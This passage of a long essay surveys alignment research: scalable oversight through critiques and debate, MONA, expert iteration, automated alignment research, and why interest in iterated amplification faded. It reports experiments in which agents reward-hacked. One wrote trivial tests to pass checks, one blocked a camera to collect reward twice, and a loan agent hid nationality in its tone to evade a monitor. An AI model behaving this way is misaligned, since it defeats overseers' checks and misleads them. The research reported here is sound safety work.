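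A year later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simpler kind of help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they trained models to point out flaws in short summaries. For example, one summary set a story about a king called Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the critique identified the setting as a video game. People found about 50 per cent more flaws with these critiques. When a summary was deliberately misleading, the critiques helped people find the intended flaw 50 per cent more often.

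Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to fault. This is encouraging because an assistant has to keep up with the system it helps to judge. But Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could detect flawed answers with how well they could describe the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models grew. A large model may therefore detect a mistake without explaining it to the person judging the answer. Christiano had by then left OpenAI to study the broader problem, of which this is a small, measurable case.

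### Help for weaker judges in 2025 and 2026

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a task on which the AI was already a better judge than the humans. Paid participants and a model with a search engine checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
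| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results | 91.3% |

People could improve on the AI on the 280 sentences it was least sure about, because it was right on only 60.5 per cent of them, compared with 71.3 per cent for a majority vote of unaided people. When people saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. Search results and quotations alone helped without misleading them, but this benefit disappeared as people became more practised, and the more leading forms of help then made them less accurate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a rater who always accepts a persuasive explanation adds nothing to the AI's judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it hard to give useful help to people who knew that an AI was usually right.

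*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides the expertise among human supervisors instead of dividing the question. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and, for each patient, a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random. If the AI gives the excluded diagnosis in 5 per cent of cases, it is probably wrong in about 20 per cent, because each wrong answer has a one in four chance of being the one ruled out. This method estimates the error rate of an AI that no single expert could check, but it doesn't show which of the remaining answers are wrong.

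When the judge is also a model, an independent critic sometimes helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a coding or logic problem and argue for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The last column below shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

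| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two smallest changes could have been due to chance. Differences in problem-solving ability do not explain the pattern, because the coding pair with the largest gap showed no gain. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. There were only five pairings, and a program could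 check every answer, whereas people most need this kind of help on tasks that no program can check.

Debate has also modestly improved people's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, but the experiment deliberately included many people who started with a false view of the topic. Hearing a single advocate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although the fall could have been due to chance.

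These experiments use one layer of help, whereas iterated amplification needs a chain in which each trusted system helps to oversee the next. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used results from four games between models of different strength to estimate how often such a chain would succeed. With a gap of 400 Elo points, the estimate was 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the other three games. In chess, a player with that advantage would win about ten points for each one lost. The estimates fall for stronger systems and depend on a fitted model of how oversight improves with general ability.

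Researchers have also started using debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before a judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in ways the designer would not want, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback instead of human feedback. Carro and colleagues consider their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker judge. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, though laboratories don't publish everything they do.

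### Approving each step

Process supervision also stays close to human judgement, but it checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. If a model reaches the right answer because two sign errors cancel out, training on the final answer rewards the whole solution, while training on the steps marks both errors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* cites evidence that step-by-step supervision can work better in mathematics. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and code, and that agents doing open-ended work often take steps with no answer to check. The method keeps Christiano's focus on how a model reaches an answer, but it doesn't by itself help a judge who can't follow a step.

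Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is closer to his original approval-directed agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed it for cheating that takes several steps, such as an early action that makes a later evaluation unreliable. Unlike an ordinary agent, which also counts the rewards it expects later, a MONA agent maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards, so it learns to plan ahead only where the overseer can see the point of the plan.

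Suppose a programming agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Correct tests earn 1 point, whether thorough or trivial. The code then earns 1 point if the tests are trivial and 0.7 if they are thorough. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total of 2 points instead of 1.7. MONA gives the first step 1 point in either case, so training does not push the agent towards trivial tests.

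Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks:

- In a programming task like this one, the ordinary agent learned to write overly simple tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on hidden tests of high quality.
- In a loan task, an agent rewrote an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The data favoured decisions based on nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone, so that the same income and expenses sounded healthy for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
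- In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ended the task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box and pushed both boxes in, which earned the reward twice. The MONA agent did not.

In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how training passed credit back to earlier steps. In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary agent hid the information in its tone. It did so even when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions.

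The approval must not depend on the real outcome. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model decided on the loan, and its decision served as approval for the rewritten application. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through tone, and the cheating returned. In the grid world, quite inaccurate approval could still work if the agent could look a few steps further ahead.

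MONA clearly limits performance. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared the experts' view would have marked it down, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. MONA also can't stop an agent from cheating in a single step, such as by writing code that just lists the expected answers or by misleading the overseer about an action's value.

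Amplification was meant to raise this limit by giving the overseer better help, whereas MONA keeps the agent within the overseer's existing ability. Developers who wanted a much more capable agent would therefore still need a way to improve the overseer's judgement. Training a model to supply the approval may also be difficult. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), agents with learned approval did not fully optimise the task, though they were trained for far fewer steps than the roughly one million used in the original.

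### Training on a model's own improved answers

Expert iteration, the part of iterated amplification that spread most widely, doesn't need a human judge. A model makes many attempts at a problem or searches for a long time, a checker selects the successes, and the model trains on them. If a model solves a problem one time in 20, 64 attempts have about a 96 per cent chance of including a correct solution. Training on such solutions makes success more common, and the model can then start to solve harder problems.

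Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, often learn in a similar way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a model answers one question four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The algorithm compares each reward with the average, 0.625, then makes the two best answers more likely and the other two less likely. Developers often follow this with distillation, training a smaller or faster model on the long, successful chains.

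This is amplification and distillation in the general sense, with an outside check that Christiano's version lacked, since a program can mark the answer to a maths problem. But iterated amplification defined a good answer as one that a person would reach with enough trustworthy help. Here any answer that passes the check counts as good, even if a person would approve of none of the steps in the chain of thought that led to it.

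Reasoning models have also moved away from human ways of reasoning, which iterated amplification was meant to learn from. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training these models directly on experts' solutions can make them worse. Experts skip steps and leave out their false starts, while the models have learned to backtrack and correct themselves. The paper proposes having the model rewrite each expert solution in its own style before training on it, although the rewritten version may jump to the expert's result without justifying it.

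Distillation does not reliably preserve good behaviour either. DeepSeek gave its R1 reasoning model extra safety training, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines two small, already trained models that were further trained on about 800,000 of R1's answers, with no documented safety training of their own. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds that simple distillation to improve reasoning systematically weakens a model's safety. These findings cover harmful requests and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which is a much narrower question than whether the model shares its overseer's aims. But Christiano's argument required every round of distillation to preserve trustworthiness, and ordinary distillation can fail to preserve good behaviour in a single round.

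Systems that delegate to sub-agents look even more like HCH. A lead model divides a job, gives each part to another model with its own instructions, and combines the reports. If developers then train a new model on the results, they complete one round of iterated amplification. However, the lead model chooses how to divide the job, and its goal is usually to finish it. Ten sub-agents might each make the requested change to a program and together remove a security check that none of them could see in full. Yudkowsky had raised this problem about a tree of well-meaning people, and replacing the people with models doesn't solve it.

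### Automated alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI adopted a plan to use AI systems to help align their successors. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, with a four-year deadline and a promise of 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, test whether it could be trusted, and then run it on a large scale to work on aligning more capable systems. Christiano had also hoped that each trusted system could help produce the next. But OpenAI's plan required people to judge new research, which is harder to check than an answer built from their own questions.

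OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The plan ended before anyone had tested its central idea, so its failure is poor evidence about whether automated alignment research can work.

Later evidence suggests that models are unreliable judges of research. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave models two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that differed only in one planted flaw. Leading models often failed to choose the sound proposal, and their choice could depend on which one they read first. They also favoured detailed, conventional designs even when the flaw was in the detail or convention. Real reviewers have a harder task because they have no sound copy for comparison. The study did not test whether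 models make such mistakes in their own designs, so it is stronger evidence against leaving review to them than against letting them propose experiments.

People can't easily do all the reviewing themselves. If automated researchers run 1,000 experiments a week and each takes an hour to check, a laboratory needs 25 full-time reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known published work on extending human oversight to such large volumes of code and experiments. Most research on scalable oversight studies how a person can judge a single answer that is too difficult to check unaided, but a laboratory that automates its research will also have too many answers to check.

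### Did iterated amplification win?

Scalable oversight and reasoning models arguably kept parts of iterated amplification. Many of the strongest models learn by imitating the results of their own slower work, and researchers use models to help people judge other models. The 2018 reward-modelling proposal and the book experiment explicitly built on Christiano's method.

Reasoning models kept the loop that makes a model more capable, but iterated amplification deserves less credit for that loop than it usually gets. AlphaGo Zero was already using one in 2017, and expert iteration would probably have spread to language models without Christiano. His particular contribution was to put a person's judgement inside every round, which reasoning models leave out.

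The reply also understates how much of the judging half survives in critiques, debate and MONA. So far these methods have mostly produced modest gains over one layer of help, often on tasks with known answers. These results are enough to keep the research going, but much less than Christiano needed.

A forum post titled *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* argues that Ought's difficulties did not settle whether the method works, because it doesn't require people to finish each sub-question quickly. Nobody replied, but the point is fair. A person could spend a week on a question with capable assistants, rather than ten minutes with a stranger's notes. None of the experiments described here ran several rounds of having people work that way on open-ended questions and then training a new model on their answers.

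## Refutation, changed technology, careers and money: why attention moved

Most of the people who worked on these designs turned to other work, although no experiment has shown that iterated amplification fails and the quantilizer's guarantee from 2015 still holds. Some of their reasons were technical, but the arrival of language models, the needs of AI companies and the small size of the field also contributed. Some of these causes explain why an author left a design, while others explain why people kept one part of it and neglected the rest.

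### How far attention moved

Five of the eleven proposals in Evan Hubinger's 2020 overview built on amplification, one on recursive reward modelling and one on debate. None was a quantilizer or an impact measure, although Turner published his SafeLife results that year.

A few years later, researchers favoured other directions. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a summary of interviews with 17 safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance and black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Amplification, which had made up nearly half of Hubinger's list, was not among their favourites. The sample was small, depended partly on whom the interviewer could easily reach, and included nobody from MIRI.

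The vocabulary stayed in use after attention moved. It appears in the 2024 survey by Ji and colleagues, and Google DeepMind, in its 2025 plan, calls its work on judging difficult tasks "amplified oversight".

A subject's share of a field can fall just because the field grows. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. If ten people work on a subject in a field of 100, and the same ten still work on it when the field reaches 1,000, its share drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Several of the main authors did stop working on these designs, but newcomers who chose other subjects probably account for much of the decline.

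### Which explanations fit

The table compares six explanations for the loss of interest with what happened to four designs. An explanation fits if it accounts for both the loss of interest and its timing. These judgements rest on few cases, and several are debatable.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Quantilizers | Impact measures | HCH and iterated amplification | Shutdown indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
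| Technical refutation | People leave after a proof or experiment shows that the design fails | Fails | Partly | Partly | Fits |
| Language models replaced the imagined reward-maximiser | People leave once language models dominate, and designs suited to them do better | Fails | Partly | Fails | Fails |
| Key people left | Work stops when one or two researchers go | Partly | Fits | Partly | Partly |
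| Companies prefer work that improves products | Only the commercially useful parts survive | Partly | Fails | Partly | Fails |
| The design makes systems less useful | The most restrictive designs go first | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fails |
| Researchers prefer results they can test soon | Designs that are easy to test survive | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fits |

Refutation best explains why attention left shutdown indifference, since Soares and colleagues proved that their own formula gave an agent no reason to build obedient machines. The proof ruled out the formula, but Thornley and others later took up the same problem with a different method. Taylor and colleagues described the main difficulty with quantilizers, the choice of base distribution, in 2016, when their agenda was just starting. That difficulty therefore doesn't explain why MIRI turned elsewhere a year later. Christiano's counterexamples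 to amplification were serious, but they concerned a worst case that he had chosen to guard against.

The explanation that language models drew attention away fits the dates poorly. MIRI changed direction in 2017, Christiano had his doubts by early 2018, and the critics of impact measures wrote in 2019, all before language models dominated the field. Turner did say that language models made the vase-breaking robot seem quaint, but that was two years after he had called his method pointless for aligning AGI. Language models should also have helped iterated amplification, which needs a system that answers questions in words.

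Researchers did change their expectations of what advanced AI would look like, however. Seven of the people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a language model with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected it to look like AlphaGo. He guessed that general AI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo.

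The older picture of AI systems as reward maximisers may also apply again. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026), Christiano wrote that developers train AI agents with reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. He thinks recent incidents show that such agents could undermine human control in practice as well as in theory. Anyone who dropped quantilizers or impact measures because language models didn't maximise reward therefore has some reason to reconsider them.

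Departures mattered because so few people worked on each design. When Turner and Krakovna moved on, impact measures lost two of their main advocates. But this doesn't explain why they left or why nobody replaced them.

Making AI less useful explains more of the shift in attention. Google DeepMind rejected quantilizers for this reason in its plan, and several critics of impact measures thought developers would weaken or drop the penalty. This explanation doesn't apply to shutdown indifference, because its inventors wanted an agent that would pursue its normal goal at full strength until someone pressed the shutdown button.

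Researchers tended to prefer proposals they could test quickly. Two of the interviewees who discussed language models thought that researchers should concentrate on them regardless of how likely they were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that doesn't exist. This preference hurt iterated amplification, since a realistic test needs many people, several rounds of training and tasks without known answers. Impact measures were an exception, because they were among the easiest designs to test and still lost support. Turner's experiments in SafeLife went fairly well, but he abandoned the approach within two years.

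Researchers kept working on assistance games despite similar obstacles. Carey published a counterexample in 2017, the calculations were too large for realistic tasks until recently, and companies had no obvious product to build from the idea. But Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, and a university group that trains students may keep a subject going after its first authors lose interest. Quantilizers and impact measures had no comparable group.

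### The engineering done in the name of oversight

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, has made the most detailed case that AI companies redirected the field. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argues that the theory of scalable oversight was "immediately decoupled" from the engineering its authors went on to do. Around 2018, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, Irving proposed debate and Leike proposed recursive reward modelling. But they and Amodei built RLHF, first for simple behaviour in toy environments and then for language models.

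Ngo thinks a far-sighted developer who cared only about capability would have done very little of this engineering differently. The researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards better oversight, but he thinks they more or less never took the next step. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, neither of which got very far.

He follows the same pattern through three companies:

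- At OpenAI, alignment researchers joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, partly because a model that looks things up might be more honest. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
- At DeepMind, Irving helped to start the company's first large language model in 2020, then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that a real chatbot needed RLHF.
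- At Anthropic, the first paper proposed to work on alignment directly by training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the company had to build the product before it could align it.

One piece of Ngo's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He points out that the theory of amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, while the engineers added reinforcement learning to improve performance. But Christiano doubted as early as 2016 that imitation alone would be enough, and Leike's proposal used reinforcement learning from the start.

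"Immediately" is also too strong, because OpenAI tested parts of the theory in the 2018 experiment on five computing problems, the book summaries and the model-written critiques. But none of this work reached the repeated rounds with a human judge that the theory required, so Ngo is right about where the effort ended up.

Ngo's explanation for this is partly psychological. An argument about what would have happened otherwise is hard to check, so people can usually find one that supports the work they already want to do. He includes himself, and writes that the attraction of money, prestige and power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He may well be right about himself, but he has less evidence about other people. He withdrew one accusation, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale, after readers gave him contrary evidence, including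 that the paper had been delayed by about six months.

### Christiano's defence of work on human feedback

Christiano had already answered some of this in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), where he stood by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate what an AI system does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate. Developers would then need better ways to help evaluators, which was the purpose of amplification. He added that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment.

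On this account, the theory and the engineering belonged together. This is a reasonable defence of the order in which he did things, but it doesn't explain why so much more work went into the first step than the second.

Christiano also argued that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, since imitation and other simple techniques worked nearly as well for commercial purposes. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to believe just after ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT's release had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Another commenter thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have built ChatGPT anyway, with RLHF or something equally good. If RLHF was as valuable as the first commenter believed, the second is more likely to be right, because other developers had a strong reason to invent it.

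Ngo cited a result from InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Beth Barnes replied that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of its particular raters. Ngo accepted that this might shrink the advantage considerably, but he still thought Christiano should have discussed the result.

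Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, he wrote, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this reasoning to defend speeding up almost every input to AI, each time assuming that some other input would limit progress later. If researchers speed up algorithms, investment and chip production for the same reason, few inputs remain that could limit progress.

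### How others answered Ngo

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended RLHF as the right first step in a comment on *What just happened?*. If debate seems to produce better answers, researchers need the simpler method for comparison to tell whether the improvement came from the debate or just from the human ratings used along the way. This is a good reason to try RLHF before more complex methods, but not to skip those methods.

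Marks agreed that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. He accepted that his own approach resembles Christiano's and Leike's, and that he ought to change it if theirs made things worse. But he thought Ngo had hardly counted the benefits, such as models doing far less damage than they could and writing out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Ngo answered that most of the good news was luck, and that nobody can reliably calculate what would have happened otherwise.

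In the same discussion, Marks said that he publishes less than he used to. Much of his work applies obvious techniques to Anthropic's own training, some of it involves proprietary details, and some would also make models more commercially valuable. Outsiders who count papers will therefore underestimate how much work on oversight continues inside companies. But the work he describes is fairly close to the kind Ngo complains about.

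Another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's 2020 research on summarising Reddit posts. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been happy to see researchers realise that the method would break down if optimised too hard, the problem quantilizers were meant to address, and then measure how much optimisation it could withstand. Ngo found this surprising and said it moved him somewhat towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

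Another objection was that Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for the much smaller Alignment Research Center, an odd move if researchers mainly wanted prestige. Ngo replied that the rewards of working at a leading company diminish after a few years, so departures don't conflict much with his view. But if both joining and leaving a company fit the theory, neither is much evidence for it.

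Someone who had studied Goodhart's law on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team, almost certainly Leo Gao, agreed with much of Ngo's history. This person remembered telling colleagues that WebGPT's case for honesty was not good, and no longer endorses the reasons for expecting the Goodhart research to help with alignment, although that research produced some of the clearest curves in the field. Christiano did not address Ngo's argument in his September statement about joining the board.

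### Funding, deadlines and credit

Pressure also came from outside the companies. An article in Transformer describes a field in which a few funders, most of them tied to the effective altruism movement, support researchers who often live near one another and share friends and offices. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. The article warns that groupthink can be mistaken for truth in such a small community and that research concentrates on a few ideas.

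Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, one of the favourites in the FAR.AI interviews. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Google DeepMind has since scaled back some of its own interpretability work, so the directions that replaced amplification may not last either.

Funding explains less about why the older designs lost attention. Habryka backed Turner's grant in 2019 despite doubts about impact measures. If funders had supported only approaches they believed in, Turner might have stopped that work three years earlier.

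The expectation that AGI would arrive soon probably had more influence. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Such a person has little reason to begin a five-year project on how people split up questions, even if it is the most promising idea available. As more researchers came to expect AGI soon, more of them had reason to prefer projects that could affect the next model.

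Companies also influence which research gets done. A former OpenAI employee said that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that people were less willing to start projects if they expected trouble publishing the results. This would discourage some research on failures of oversight, though the employee's account isn't about any of the designs discussed here.

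Researchers also get little credit for harm that doesn't happen. Jan Kulveit wrote in reply to Ngo that in 2023 his research group in Prague had noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and had deliberately not written about them. Nobody rewarded the group for this, and it had trouble keeping people and raising money, although its funding improved in 2026. A quantilizer has a similar disadvantage, because if it works, the user sees a slightly worse answer and never learns about the disaster a maximiser would have caused.

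Commercial incentives may best explain which parts of these proposals survived. Companies kept best-of-N sampling and training on a model's own successful answers, which produce improvements that customers notice. They mostly did without a hard cap on unlikely actions or human judgement in every round of training, which guard against failures that seldom show up in a demonstration. Companies and their researchers could drop these safeguards without refuting the case for them.

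Safety researchers' habit of talking mainly to each other may have made the losses harder to repair. In 2023 David Krueger, an academic, listed reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. If only a dozen people discuss a design on a forum, few can take it over when its author moves on.

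Researchers disagree about what went wrong. Those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* variously mentioned too much reliance on theoretical argument, too little independent thought, insularity, and support for the leading AI companies. Someone who thinks the field relied too much on theory would probably welcome the move away from HCH and quantilizers, while someone worried about a lack of independent thought might suspect that researchers were following one another.

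### Telling fashion from reasonable updating

When many people leave a subject at about the same time, it is hard to tell from outside whether they changed their minds because of new evidence or simply followed others. The reason they left determines how much their leaving should count against the design.

Suppose researchers can tell whether a design is hopeless with 70 per cent accuracy, both for designs that are hopeless and for designs that aren't. If one researcher calls a design hopeless, the odds that it is hopeless rise by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If five reach that verdict independently, the odds rise by a factor of about 69. But if four of them only copied the first, the factor is still 2.3. Researchers in this field share offices, funders and a forum, so the true factor is probably much closer to 2.3 than to 69.

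Reasons with a known date are the best evidence of independent judgement. Before language models made other work attractive, Christiano could already name the kind of task that troubled him, so his case looks mostly like reasonable updating. Turner's case looks more mixed, since no new result prompted his change of mind. Ought's move from experiments to building a research assistant followed inconclusive data, so it is weak evidence either way.

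It would also help to check whether people apply the same objection to the work that replaced the old design. If lost performance was a good reason to reject quantilizers, it should count against MONA too, unless MONA provides more safety for the same loss. A researcher who rejected HCH because nobody could test it in realistic conditions should also ask whether plans for automated alignment research can be tested in those conditions.

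The clearest sign that researchers are responding to evidence would be that they return to a proposal when their reason for leaving it disappears. Nobody has run a long, realistic experiment on iterated amplification, and capable AI assistants have removed one obstacle to doing so. If several groups ran one and got poor results, the neglect of amplification would look justified. If nobody runs one even though it has become much easier, fashion or incentives become the more likely explanation for the neglect.

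Ngo wants researchers to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to acknowledge publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Christiano has partly done this for his current work at the Alignment Research Center by saying how soon he expects to find out if it fails. Ngo is somewhat worried that this research, too, will diverge from the engineering done under its name.
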